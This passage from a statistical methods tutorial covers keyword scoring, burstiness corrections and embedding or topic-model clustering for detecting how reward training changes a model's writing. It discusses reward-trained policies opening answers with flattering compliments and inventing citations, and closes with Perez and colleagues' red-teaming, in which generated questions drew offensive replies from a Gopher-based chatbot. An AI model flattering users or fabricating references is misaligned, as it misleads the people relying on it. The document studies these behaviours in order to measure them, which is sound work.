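With a pooled prior a tenth the size of each corpus, "additionally" scores 13.6 and "captivated" 6.6, so "additionally" correctly ranks higher. But pooling uses the same data twice, to set the prior and to test against it.

In the Senate data, the informative prior removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the Republican top 20 and replaced them with stems such as "aliv", "infant" and "brutal". Monroe and colleagues set the size of the prior at 500 words per party per day, roughly what each party said on an average topic. Kessler prefers a prior ten times the size of each corpus, and describes a study of restaurant reviews that used the raw background counts as the prior.

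The size of the prior changes the results. On film reviews, the sizing Kessler attributes to Monroe and colleagues pushed "fun" and "entertaining" below the usual threshold for positive words. With a very large prior, "winning", a rare word found only in positive reviews, outranked more common words.

Monroe and colleagues also tried a Laplace prior, which sets most words' differences to exactly zero. It left a short list of words for speeches on abortion and almost none for speeches congratulating sports teams, where nobody would expect the parties to differ. It takes far more computation than the Dirichlet prior, so analysts mostly use the Dirichlet.

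### Chi-square and log-likelihood

Keyword software has long used two other scores. Both start from a table with four cells, which hold the counts of the word and of all other words in each corpus. Let O be the observed count in a cell and E the count it would have if both corpora used the word at the same rate. Then

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}, \qquad G^2 = 2\sum O \log\frac{O}{E}.$$

Pearson's chi-square and the log-likelihood ratio both test whether a word's frequency differs between two corpora. The log-likelihood ratio is more reliable when expected counts are below about five. For either statistic, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. Neither has a sign, so the analyst has to check separately in which corpus the word is more frequent.

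Monroe and colleagues found that a cut-off on chi-square selects nearly the same words as a cut-off on z. This holds when the word has a reasonable count on both sides. For "additionally", chi-square is 421. Its square root, 20.5, can be fairly compared with the z-score of 4.8 from the flat prior. Chi-square handles zero counts well.

It does less well in large corpora, where almost every difference comes out as significant. *Getting rid of the Chi-square and Log-likelihood tests for analysing vocabulary differences* (Bestgen, 2017) describes a comparison of literary and academic English, with 15 million words of each, in which more than 90% of 10,333 words passed a significance threshold of one in a million. UCREL's *Log-likelihood and effect size calculator*, a web tool from Lancaster University, notes a growing movement to report the size of a difference as well as its significance.

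Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared 20,259 papers on language processing from 2020–2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to 2024. They used log-likelihood to measure the strength of each word's change and the ratio of its frequencies to find the direction. Of 71,993 words, 13% had changed significantly. "Utilize" and "comprehensive" rose while "use" and "good" fell. "Prompt" also rose and "embedding" fell because research topics had changed, so a word list from two periods mixes changes in style with changes in subject.

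Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, had the same problem when comparing medical abstracts from 2020 and 2024. They kept the roughly 7,300 words that passed a chi-square test and ranked them by percentage increase. "Omicron" and "metaverse" ranked near the top. They then removed by hand the words whose increase could be explained by science or world events.

### An example: two Llama models and 9,853 abstracts

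Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared two models on the same texts to avoid the problem of changing subject matter. They split each of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 in half, gave the first half to Llama 3.2-3B Base (a pretrained model) and Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, and asked each model to continue it. They labelled each word with its part of speech, kept the words whose rates differed significantly by a chi-square test, and ranked those by percentage increase from Base to Instruct. The top five were "nuanced", "nuance" as a verb, "firstly", "reliance" and "generalizability".

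The instruct model used 814 words significantly more than the pretrained model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did in the real second halves. Juzek and Ward attribute the increases mainly to training on human preferences, and they then tested whether people prefer texts with such words. The comparison can't isolate the effect of that training, because it starts from the pretrained model.

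Juzek and Ward did not calculate z-scores, but their published rates are precise enough to recover the counts. The rates imply about 1.64 million counted words for the pretrained model and 1.77 million for the instruct model. The paper gives 2.3 and 2.2 million words for the full corpora, so the counts probably leave out some tokens. The last three columns below come from the recovered counts. The pooled prior is as large as each corpus.

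| Word | Pretrained | Instruct | Increase | z, no prior | z, pooled prior | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 1 | 91 | 8,343% | 4.4 | 6.1 | 82 |
| reliance | 2 | 71 | 3,194% | 4.9 | 5.3 | 60 |
| underscore | 7 | 221 | 2,829% | 8.8 | 9.2 | 185 |
| radar | 1 | 29 | 2,591% | 3.2 | 3.3 | 24 |
| theanine | 1 | 19 | 1,663% | 2.8 | 2.6 | 15 |
| secondly | 10 | 183 | 1,598% | 8.7 | 8.1 | 143 |

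Ranking by percentage increase puts "theanine", an amino acid found in tea, above "secondly", which has ten times as much evidence. Juzek and Ward's table lists 19 words, and 14 of them occurred exactly once in the pretrained model's corpus, so their ranking depends on a single use. If the pretrained model had written "nuanced" twice instead of once, the word's percentage increase would have halved. Ranking the 19 words by z-score without a prior puts the five words that the pretrained model used more than once at the top, with "underscore" first.

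That ranking is also biased, because the log-odds ratio of a word that appears once in the pretrained corpus has a variance of at least 1, however often the instruct model uses the word. This drops "nuanced" to sixth. The pooled prior partly corrects the bias. It adds about 44 imaginary uses of "nuanced" to the pretrained corpus, which shrinks the log-odds ratio from 4.4 to 1.0 but shrinks the standard error by a larger factor, from 1.0 to 0.17. As a result, "nuanced" rises to fifth. The same prior lowers z by about 30% for a common word that appears at nearly the same rate in both corpora, which is why function words moved down the list in the Senate data.

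A prior ten times as large as each corpus gives z-scores of 2.7 for "nuanced" and 4.1 for "underscore". At that size, every z-score in the table is about 0.30 times the square root of the word's chi-square, so the ranking is the same as by chi-square. Z-scores computed with a heavy prior are still useful for sorting words, but the usual cut-offs no longer apply. A sensible default is to use a moderate informative prior and check the raw counts of the top-ranked words.

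The results also depend on how the program splits and labels words. "Nuance" as a verb has 69 uses in the instruct corpus and one in the pretrained corpus. These are probably the adjective "nuanced", mislabelled, since the list also contains a verb "multifacete". Merging the verb and adjective entries gives 160 uses against two and a z-score of 6.1 without any prior, compared with 4.4 and 4.1 for the separate entries.

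### Words come in bursts

Juzek and Ward explain that "radar" is on the list because several of the sampled abstracts were about radar. Only the instruct model used the word in its continuations. That may reflect a real difference, such as the instruct model staying on topic more, but it isn't a preference for the word itself.

All three scores treat every word as a separate draw from the vocabulary, so 29 uses in a handful of answers count as much as 29 uses in 29 answers. But once an unusual word appears in a text, it is far more likely to appear again, which linguists call burstiness. Bestgen describes a study in which "thalidomide" came out as one of the most typical words of British English, although all 55 uses were in one text.

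Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, give a similar case from British fiction, where male authors used the name Matilda 408 times and female authors 169 times. In a chi-square test, the probability of such a gap arising by chance is below one in 10,000, and the z-score is about 11. But only five of the 409 texts contain the name, and one text contains all 408 of the men's uses. Tests that compare whole texts found no significant difference, with p-values from 0.19 to 0.78.

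They also used a null split to measure how often this goes wrong. They divided 400 of the texts at random into two groups of 200, tested 3,302 words for a difference, and repeated this 500 times. Random halves have no real difference between them, so a sound test should give a p-value below 1% in about 1% of the splits, below 10% in about 10%, and so on. Chi-square failed this check for 57.6% of the words and log-likelihood for 65%, including some very frequent ones. Tests that treated each text as one unit failed for 3.6% to 4.8%, mostly infrequent, unevenly spread words.

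Bestgen looked for words whose frequency differs between British and American English in two corpora of a million words each, then checked whether each difference went the same way in much larger corpora. Chi-square found 577 words, and 83% of them went the same way. Two permutation tests, which compare whole texts, found 122 and 104 words, and 99% went the same way. A word with no real difference would still agree half the time, so the 83% suggests that about a third of the chi-square list was noise. But the stricter permutation tests missed many differences that held up, since chi-square found about 480 of these, about four times as many as either permutation test.

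For reward training, the unit to resample is the prompt, with all its answers from both policies. One method is the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws 1,000 prompts at random with replacement from the original 1,000, recomputes δ for every word from their answers, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The standard deviation of a word's δ across the repeats replaces σ in the formula. This standard deviation is large for a word that appears only in answers to four prompts, because some draws include those prompts several times and others leave them out.

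The other way is to swap labels. If training had changed nothing, the two answers to a prompt would be interchangeable, so the analyst swaps them at random, prompt by prompt, and counts how often the shuffled score is as extreme as the real one. If four abstracts supplied all 29 uses of "radar", and we ignore the pretrained model's single use, all four would fall on the same side in one shuffle out of eight, whereas a z-score of 3.2 suggests a chance of about one in 800.

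Mildenberger (2023) points out in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests* that shuffling works with practically any score, including a plain log ratio. Shuffling is slow for very small probabilities, because showing a probability of one in a million takes at least a million shuffles, so Bestgen's program runs the quick test first and shuffles only the words that pass. If the tuned policy writes much longer answers, the bootstrap is the safer choice, since the two answers are not interchangeable.

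A simpler safeguard is to count the answers that contain the word at least once and apply McNemar's test to those yes-or-no results. Repeats within an answer then no longer count, but answer length affects the result again, because a 420-word answer has more chances to contain any given word than a 180-word one.

### A cut-off for a whole vocabulary

A cut-off of |z| above 1.96 flags 5% of unchanged words by chance, or about 2,500 in a vocabulary of 50,000 where no word has changed. *Marked Pedagogies* used this cut-off, along with a minimum of 30 occurrences.

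The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For a 5% chance of any false alarm among 50,000 words, each word needs a p-value below 0.05/50,000, or one in a million, which means |z| above about 4.9. WordSmith Tools, a popular keyword program, uses this threshold by default. In the table, "underscore" and "secondly" pass easily, while "radar" and "theanine" fail. "Nuanced" fails without a prior, although its chi-square of 82 is far above the equivalent threshold of 23.9. A strict threshold doesn't solve the problem of burstiness either, since the chi-square for "radar" is right at the threshold and "thalidomide" would pass any threshold.

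A second set of prompts allows a less strict cut-off. The analyst takes the 50 highest-scoring words from the first set and tests only those on the second, with a significance threshold of 0.05/50, or |z| above about 3.3. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses a similar but simpler check. It calculates each word's z-score separately on two benchmarks and ranks words by the lower score, so a word that stands out on only one benchmark moves down the list.

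Small samples can also mislead when a study counts only one feature. Freeburg counted em dashes in ten essays each from the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. He found four in the pretrained model's 8,186 words and none in the tuned model's 9,241, and concludes that tuning drove them towards zero in this family of models. If both models used em dashes at the same rate, all four would still appear in the pretrained model's text about 5% of the time, and in one text or the other about 13% of the time. All four could also have come from one essay, which would make the evidence weaker.

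### Phrases and the first five words

The same formulas work for two-word and three-word phrases. The vocabulary is much larger, so the cut-off has to be higher. One habit also produces several entries in the list. For example, a policy that has learned to write "great question" will raise the scores of "great", "question" and "great question", as well as the words that usually follow.

Stock openers are easiest to detect by counting the first five words of each answer separately. Suppose "great question" opens 260 of the tuned policy's 1,000 answers and 12 of the base policy's, and occurs nowhere else. Its z-score is 7.5 over whole answers, where the tuned policy's longer answers dilute it, and 10.6 over the first five words, where both corpora are the same size. Counting only openings also limits burstiness, since each answer has only one.

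Counting one- to three-word phrases within the opening works better than counting all five words as a single item, because it groups openings that share a phrase such as "Great question". If the whole opening were one item, "Great question! There are several" and "Great question! The short answer" would be separate entries, and 410 compliments could be split among a hundred rare strings.

Closing phrases need the same treatment. If both policies end all 1,000 answers with the same sign-off, the sign-off's z-score over whole answers is about −19 only because the tuned policy's answers are longer. Counting the last few words separately avoids this error.

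Cleaning the text before scoring it can remove what the analyst wants to find. Juzek and Ward wanted to compare scientific prose, so they asked GPT-4o to delete commentary such as "Certainly, here is ..." from the continuations. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it meant their list could not contain a stock opener. A study of reward training should score the raw answers first.

### Citations, real and invented

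In the invented example, the number of answers with a made-up citation rises from 10 to 60. Suppose uses of "et al.", which appears in most references, rise from 50 to 260. Because answers have also grown longer, its rate per word rises only by a factor of 2.2. Its z-score is 5.2, which passes the strict cut-off. Years in brackets and journal names would probably become more common too.

The formula uses only the two counts, the sizes of the corpora and the prior, so the score would be 5.2 whether the 210 extra references were all to real papers or all invented. Each invented name or title appears only once or twice, so none gets a high z-score unless the policy keeps inventing the same author. At best, an analyst can use the list to decide which answers to check.

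## Grouping answers: embedding clusters and topic models

A word list spreads one habit over many entries, so the analyst has to notice which entries belong together. Grouping whole answers by similarity might do this automatically, and it might also find habits that have no fixed wording. The usual method is to pool the answers of both policies, cluster them, and look for clusters with far more answers from one policy than from the other.

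### The pipeline, step by step

The analyst starts by turning each answer into an embedding. An embedding model is a neural network that developers train to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, which may be several thousand numbers long. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. Many models compute a vector for every token and then average them. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) did this for the answers of 32 models to the same 10,000 prompts, and got 4,096 numbers per answer.

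Embedding vectors have so many coordinates that nearly all pairs of points lie about equally far apart, so most analysts compress the vectors before clustering. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the directions along which the vectors vary most. UMAP, a non-linear alternative, is designed to keep each text's nearest neighbours close to it. PCA can discard a small change in style, because style may account for little of the variance.

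Reducing embeddings to two dimensions for a plot is even riskier. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a claim that metaphors about time from 25 models form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They collected metaphors on 12 topics from 15 newer models. The two main directions held only 25–41% of the variance, and 60 to 110 directions were needed to reach 90%.

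Next comes the clustering itself. In k-means, the analyst chooses a number of clusters k, and the program places k centres among the vectors. It assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. This lowers the total

$$J = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert e_i - \mu_j\rVert^2,$$

where e_i is the embedding of answer i and μ_j is the centre of cluster C_j. Every answer ends up in some cluster, however badly it fits.

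HDBSCAN instead builds clusters from dense regions. For each answer, it finds the distance to the m-th nearest neighbour, which is small in a crowded region. If the distance between two answers is smaller than the larger of their neighbour distances, HDBSCAN raises it to that value, which pushes isolated answers away from the rest. It links all the answers into a tree using the shortest distances, then cuts the links from longest to shortest. Groups that stay together over a wide range of cuts become clusters, and leftover answers count as noise. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size rather than the number of clusters. On the metaphors, HDBSCAN found 6 to 17 clusters per topic, while a method that fits a mixture of probability distributions found 22 to 41 on the same answers.

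To compare the policies, the analyst counts the base answers b_j and tuned answers t_j in each cluster j. If each policy gave one answer per prompt, the tuned share t_j/(b_j + t_j) should be about a half in clusters that training did not affect. McNemar's test also works here, with whether each answer is in the cluster as the yes-or-no outcome and a significance threshold corrected for the number of clusters.

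Finally, the analyst has to name the clusters, either by listing each cluster's most typical words, reading the answers nearest its centre, or giving both to a language model. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, showed a language model all the clusters together, with five distinctive features and five central texts from each. They asked for labels that differ from one another and allowed "UNCLEAR" as an answer.

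### Why pooled clusters come out half and half

Two answers to the same prompt are usually about the same thing, which is a problem for this pipeline. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect on open-ended prompts. Answers to different prompts had a median cosine similarity of about 0.11, while answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas had a median of 0.70 to 0.72. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2(1 − cos), or about 1.8 for answers to different prompts and 0.6 for answers to the same one. A base model's answer and a tuned model's answer to the same prompt will therefore mostly land in the same cluster.

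The k-means total shows how large a change in style has to be before it affects the clusters. Splitting a group into parts of a and b answers, whose mean vectors lie a distance g apart, lowers J by

$$\frac{ab}{a+b}\,g^2.$$

In the invented example, 440 of the 2,000 answers open with a compliment (30 from the base policy and 410 from the tuned one). If the two groups in each split are a distance g apart, splitting the pool in half by subject lowers J by 500g², and splitting off the compliments lowers it by 343g². The compliment split lowers J more only if a compliment moves an answer more than about 1.2 times as far as a change of broad subject does. A six-word opener makes up 1.4% of a 420-word answer. Its influence is somewhat greater than that, because each token's vector also depends on the words around it, but hardly enough to move the answer that far.

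Suppose, then, that the analyst runs k-means with five clusters.

| Cluster label | Base answers | Tuned answers | Tuned share | Base answers with compliment | Tuned answers with compliment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 262 | 258 | 49.6% | 5 | 84 |
| Health and fitness | 181 | 184 | 50.4% | 6 | 83 |
| Feedback on the user's writing | 238 | 236 | 49.8% | 11 | 117 |
| History and science | 198 | 201 | 50.4% | 5 | 86 |
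| Food and travel | 121 | 121 | 50.0% | 3 | 40 |

No cluster is out of balance by more than four answers. The pipeline produces only the first four columns, and from these a reader would conclude that training had done nothing, although the share of answers that open with a compliment rose from 3% to 41%. Using more clusters would mostly split programming into Python and spreadsheets.

Theory gives some support for expecting this. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) assumes that texts come from a topic model, a statistical model in which each text mixes several topics. From this it derives that each topic has its own centre in embedding space and that every document's embedding is a weighted average of those centres. Under that assumption, a document's position mostly reflects its mix of topics. Real answers also differ in style, so the result explains why topics affect position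 but does not rule out other influences.

Clusters of real chatbot answers mostly follow topic, as the theory suggests. Jiang and colleagues used an ordinary embedding model to sort answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, into 50 clusters. The published labels include "Solving Basic Algebraic Equations" and "Stating the Current US President". A few clusters concern manner, such as one for answers that express confusion and ask for clarification. Even the cluster for numbered lists is specifically about self-help and wellness.

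Texts can still cluster by style if their styles differ enough. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) describes embeddings of American bills and tweets that clustered by source even when the texts concerned the same political issues. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (2025) embedded the outputs of five models on ten tasks and found clusters by task, plus a central cluster of generic, template-like replies that recurred across tasks and models. The outputs of a badly overoptimized policy, such as the one whose summaries all featured somebody who "stubbornly postponees" something, would probably form their own cluster, but reading a few of them would also reveal the problem.

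Clusters reflect whatever varies most, which need not be subject or style. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) embedded 100 stretches of long conversations between models from each of three runs per model family. The clusters mostly reflected persistent differences between runs and did not show stages that every conversation passed through.

### Topic models: LDA, and policy as a covariate

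K-means puts each answer in exactly one cluster, so an answer about bread that opens with flattery has to be either a bread answer or a flattery answer. A topic model allows it to be both. The classic one is Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), which David Blei and colleagues published in 2003. It treats every text as the result of an imaginary writing procedure, which Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, set out as follows:

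1. Draw the text's topic proportions θ from a Dirichlet distribution, for instance 95% baking and 5% praise.
2. Draw the number of words N.
3. For each of the N words, draw a topic from θ, then draw a word from that topic's own distribution over the vocabulary.

If β_{k,w} is the probability of word w under topic k, the chance that any given word of the text is w is

$$P(w \mid \theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k\,\beta_{k,w}.$$

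People don't write this way, and the procedure ignores word order, but it is useful in reverse. Given the real texts, an algorithm searches for topics and proportions that make those texts probable. Words that often occur in the same texts end up in the same topic. The analyst then compares the two policies' average θ_k for each topic.

In principle, LDA could find a topic for the compliments, because "great" and "question" occur together in hundreds of answers on every subject. But that topic would account for only one or two words in a hundred, even in the answers that contain it. With a limited number of topics, LDA usually fits the text better by separating cardio from weightlifting.

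Structural topic models, which Margaret Roberts, Brandon Stewart and colleagues developed for the social sciences, use information about each text while fitting the topics. Let T_d be 1 if the tuned policy wrote answer d and 0 if the base policy did. The topic proportions then come from

$$\theta_d \sim \text{LogisticNormal}(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 T_d,\ \Sigma),$$

which means drawing one number per topic from a normal distribution, whose mean may depend on the policy, and converting those numbers into proportions. The entry of γ₁ for a topic measures how much more the tuned policy writes about it. In a paired design, that entry should be close to zero for most subjects, for the same reason that the clusters are balanced.

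The policy can also affect the words within a topic. In that version,

$$\beta_{k,w}^{(T)} \propto \exp\left(m_w + \kappa_{k,w} + \kappa_{T,w} + \kappa_{T,k,w}\right),$$

where m_w is the word's overall frequency on a log scale and the other terms adjust it for the topic, the policy, and the combination of the two. The term κ_{T,w} is close to a log-odds ratio with subject matter held constant, so it would rise for "great" and "question". The combined term can show that the policy praises people's poems more than their code.

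A structural topic model is better suited to reward training than plain LDA, but much of its advantage disappears when both policies answer the same prompts, because the paired design already holds the subject constant. It is more useful when the prompts differ, as in logs of real conversations from before and after a release. The topic model also treats the two answers to one prompt as independent texts and each repetition of a word as separate evidence, so its error bars are likely to be wrong.

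### BERTopic and its word weights

BERTopic, a program by Maarten Grootendorst, joins the clustering pipeline to the vocabulary of topic models. It embeds the texts, compresses the vectors with UMAP and clusters them with HDBSCAN. It then treats each cluster as a single long document and weights its words. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, give the formula as

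$$\beta_{k,w} \propto \text{tf}_{k,w}\cdot\log\left(1+\frac{A}{\text{tf}_w}\right),$$

where tf_{k,w} is the count of word w in cluster k, tf_w is its count in all clusters together, and A is the average number of words per cluster. A word scores high if it is common in the cluster and rare overall.

The invented example has 600,000 words, so its five clusters average 120,000 each. If "recipe" occurs 300 times, always in the food cluster, it scores 300 × log(401) ≈ 1,800 there. If "question" occurs once in each of the 440 compliments and nowhere else, spread evenly over the clusters, it scores 88 × log(274) ≈ 490 in each, well below the main subject words. The word "the", at 5% of all words, scores about 9,700 in a cluster of average size and ranks first, which is why users of the program usually remove such words.

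BERTopic's word-weighting formula compares clusters with each other, without regard to which policy wrote each answer. BERTopic can also calculate word weights separately for each policy within a topic, which would raise "question" in the tuned policy's lists. This compares the policies' word use within each topic, but the log-odds ratio is better for that because it accounts for chance.

### What the cleaning and the length limit remove

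The usual text preparation for topic models is designed to find subjects, and it deletes most of what reward training tends to change. Analysts usually convert everything to lower case, strip punctuation and line breaks, and drop function words such as "the", "you" and "what". They often reduce words to their stems as well. If an answer opens with "Great question!" in bold and "Here's what I'd do:", followed by three bullets, only "great question" survives from the opening. The bold type, the exclamation mark, the "I" and the bullet markers all disappear. The standard word splitter in BERTopic keeps only runs of two or more letters or digits, so it drops every emoji and the word "I" by default.

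LDA and structural topic models lose this information completely, because word counts are their only input. BERTopic normally embeds the raw text, so the cleaning affects only its labels. Its clusters may then reflect formatting that cannot appear in the labels.

Newer methods can make a similar mistake. Zheng and colleagues build topic models from features of a language model's internal activity instead of words, and they first use a language model to discard features that seem irrelevant to topics, such as low-level grammatical ones. This makes sense for finding themes in a collection of poems, but someone studying reward training would want to keep those features.

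One fix is to replace formatting with made-up words before cleaning the text, such as "xbullet" for each bullet and "xemoji" for each emoji, and to keep the function words. Keeping function words makes the topics harder to read, because "the" and "of" top every topic's word list unless the analyst ranks words by how much more probable they are in one topic than in the others.

Most embedding models also have a maximum input length, and the software generally drops any text beyond it without a warning. The model in *When Meaning Stays the Same*, all-mpnet-base-v2, truncates input at 384 tokens by default. A typical answer from the base policy fits, but a 560-token answer from the tuned policy loses its last third, including any stock closing. Many newer embedding models accept thousands of tokens. For models with shorter limits, the analyst can split each answer into pieces, embed each piece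 and average the vectors.

### Subtracting the subject

The most direct repair uses the pairing. If e_i^base and e_i^tuned are the embeddings of the two answers to prompt i, the analyst clusters the differences

$$d_i = e_i^{\text{tuned}} - e_i^{\text{base}}$$

instead of the answers. Whatever the prompt contributes to both answers cancels. In the invented example, the compliment pushes 392 of the 1,000 differences in roughly the same direction, so a cluster of nearly 400 prompts is now at least possible.

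Subtraction removes the subject but doesn't amplify the opener. According to figures from Schaeffer and colleagues, the squared distance between two answers that give different ideas for the same prompt is still about a third of the squared distance between answers to unrelated prompts. Much of that distance comes from content, since one answer about insomnia may recommend less coffee and another a darker bedroom. The direction of these differences changes from prompt to prompt, so they blur the clusters without forming large ones. Averaging several answers per policy before subtracting reduces the blur.

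Clustering the differences misses any change that training makes equally to every answer. If training makes all the answers longer and more formal, for example, every d_i shifts equally and the clusters stay the same, so the analyst also needs the average difference. To check whether that average is larger than chance would produce, the analyst can randomly flip the sign of each d_i many times and recompute the average each time. This is the vector version of the label swap in the word tests. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* also compares answers prompt by prompt, but it averages the distances between them, which measures how far apart two models are without showing the direction of the difference.

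Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) give evidence for subtraction from a related problem. Their paper, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, looks for differences between two sets of texts after subtracting group averages. When each group is one prompt with two answers, subtracting the average leaves −d_i/2 for the base answer and +d_i/2 for the tuned one, so the two still differ by d_i, the paired difference. They built two sets of summaries of US Congress bills with known differences, and scored how well each method recovered the ones they cared about using F1, which penalises both missed and false differences.

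When the relevant topics were unevenly spread between the sets, subtracting averages raised F1 from 0.235 to 0.429, and also giving rare groups extra weight raised it to 0.605. When the topics were evenly spread, as they are by construction in a paired design, subtraction alone hardly helped (0.394 against 0.406). Subtraction should matter more for clustering, which groups texts by whatever varies most, than for the method tested, which knows which set each text came from and searches for features that predict it. The experiments did not test this.

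Subtracting group averages fails when a difference reverses direction between groups. Suppose training lengthens answers to simple questions and shortens answers to hard ones. The average difference d_i could then be close to zero, but the differences for the two kinds of prompt would form separate clusters, which is a good reason to cluster the differences as well as average them.

Difference vectors are hard to label because no text corresponds to them, so someone has to read the pairs of answers in a cluster or give them to a language model. Some researchers instead describe the differences in writing first and then cluster the descriptions. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) does this for pairs of models, replacing "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder so that descriptions of the same behaviour fall in one cluster whichever model shows it. *Where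 Larger Models Excel* (2026) clusters descriptions of what larger models do better. According to the paper, several near-identical descriptions from one question can pull a cluster's centre towards them.

*The Medium Is Not the Message* proposes a related method that doesn't need pairs. It removes the directions in embedding space from which a linear model can predict an unwanted property, such as a text's source or language. The cleaned embeddings did better in clustering and search. For reward training, the unwanted property would be the subject of the prompt. Removing 20 broad subjects takes out at most 19 directions, which leaves most of the space intact, but finer differences within a subject remain. Treating each of 1,000 prompts as its own subject could remove almost the whole space.

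### Embeddings that encode style

Another approach is to choose an embedding that encodes style. Most research on embeddings has concerned topics, as *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) points out, but some researchers train models to recognize whether two texts have the same author. Anna Wegmann and colleagues did this with Reddit posts. They compared texts by different authors within the same conversation, so that subject matter gave little help and the model had to rely on style.

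A policy resembles an author, so such an embedding might well sort the 2,000 answers into mostly-base and mostly-tuned clusters. That would be a clear improvement on clusters split evenly between the two. But the clusters would differ in length, openers and bullets all at once, with no indication of which mattered. The embedding may also not have learned to represent headings or bulleted summaries, because Reddit users don't write like chat models. Until somebody tests these embeddings on answers from before and after reward training, they are best used to check whether style changed, with counts and word lists to find out how.

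### Sparse-autoencoder features filtered by label

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a language model's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. This tends to make each feature correspond to one recognizable property of text. A language model then labels each feature based on example passages, and the analyst can keep only the features whose labels match the property of interest, such as tone.

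Jiang and colleagues clustered texts by the features they activated in one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used a dictionary of 65,536 features and recorded which ones were active anywhere in each text. The same reader can process answers from any policy. They measured the similarity of two texts as the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in at least one. They then grouped the texts with spectral clustering, which links similar texts in a network and divides it where the links are weak.

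To test the method on data with known groupings, the researchers generated 960 news paragraphs that varied on four independent axes: topic (health, technology, sports or politics), sentiment (positive or negative), time (past, present or future) and writing style (factual or narrative). For each axis, a language model proposed key phrases, and the researchers kept the 100 features whose labels were closest to each phrase. The filtered features recovered each axis more precisely than an ordinary dense embedding, in which no single number has a meaning of its own, or an instruction-tuned embedding, which accepts a written request about what to encode. Both embeddings produced topic clusters. The researchers filtered the features because subject matter "may otherwise dominate the clustering", as they explain in *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier write-up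 of the project.

They then clustered 1,000 solutions from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, into three groups. They prompted the instruction-tuned embedding for "step by step reasoning style" and kept the 500 features whose labels were most similar to "step by step reasoning". To score a cluster, they gave a language model only the cluster descriptions, had it assign every solution to one of them, and measured the share of the cluster's members that it assigned to the correct description. Random guessing would score about a third.

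| Embedding | What each cluster contained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Time, distance and speed problems | 0.417 |
| Dense | Costs, purchases and change | 0.938 |
| Dense | Counting objects | 0.981 |
| Instruction-tuned | Time and duration problems | 0.515 |
| Instruction-tuned | Financial problems | 0.978 |
| Instruction-tuned | Counting physical objects | 0.879 |
| Filtered features | Procedural solutions with "First" and "Then" | 0.753 |
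| Filtered features | Explanations linked by "so" and "since" | 0.548 |
| Filtered features | Direct calculations | 0.731 |

Dense embeddings have higher average accuracy than the filtered features (0.78 against 0.68), but the score measures only how well a description fits its cluster. A description like "problems about money" is easy to recognize but doesn't describe the reasoning in the solutions. Instructing the instruction-tuned embedding to focus on reasoning style barely changed its clusters.

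Jiang and colleagues also measured how tight each cluster was in the dense embedding space, compared with random samples of solutions. The dense clusters were 16 to 46 standard deviations tighter than random, and the reasoning clusters only 2 to 4. An ordinary embedding therefore barely captures differences in reasoning style, so pooled clusters would probably also miss a change in style after reward training.

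The filter's drawback is that the analyst has to name an axis beforehand. If the filter in the invented example kept only features for praise, and they worked perfectly, the flattering cluster would hold 440 answers, 93% of them from the tuned policy. But an analyst who already suspected flattery could have counted openers with far less compute. A broader filter, such as tone, can reveal more changes the analyst didn't expect.

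Sometimes the unfiltered features are enough to group texts by wording rather than subject. On film descriptions from IMDb, dense embeddings mostly grouped by genre, while the full set of features produced one cluster of descriptions that start with "A" or "An" and another of descriptions that start by naming the main character. These are opening habits, much like a stock compliment. But on the more varied Chatbot Arena answers, many of the unfiltered clusters concerned subjects or tasks, such as capital cities or recipes and workout plans.

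The method also failed on two sets of tweets that people had labelled for sentiment and emotion. Neither the embeddings nor the features recovered those labels, and the researchers could not find a combination of key phrases and number of features that worked. They suggest that a dictionary with many features for sadness and few for surprise may separate kinds of sadness before it separates sadness from surprise. Reading every answer with a 70-billion-parameter model also takes a lot of compute for a baseline.

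### Clustering the prompts instead

Clusters based on subject matter are a problem only when the analyst is looking for something else. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues used one model to generate half a million questions for a chatbot based on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. A classifier judged 18,444 of the replies offensive. To understand why, the researchers averaged simple word vectors for each question that led to an offensive reply, then grouped the questions into 100 clusters with k-means.

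One cluster contained questions about acting without consequences, such as what the chatbot would do if it could steal anything and get away with it. Another contained questions about mistakes and embarrassing moments. The clusters suggested that the chatbot goes along with questions whose premise it should reject, and that questions about embarrassing moments tend to draw sexual or vulgar replies. An embedding that encodes subject was the right choice because the researchers wanted to know which subjects led to problematic replies.

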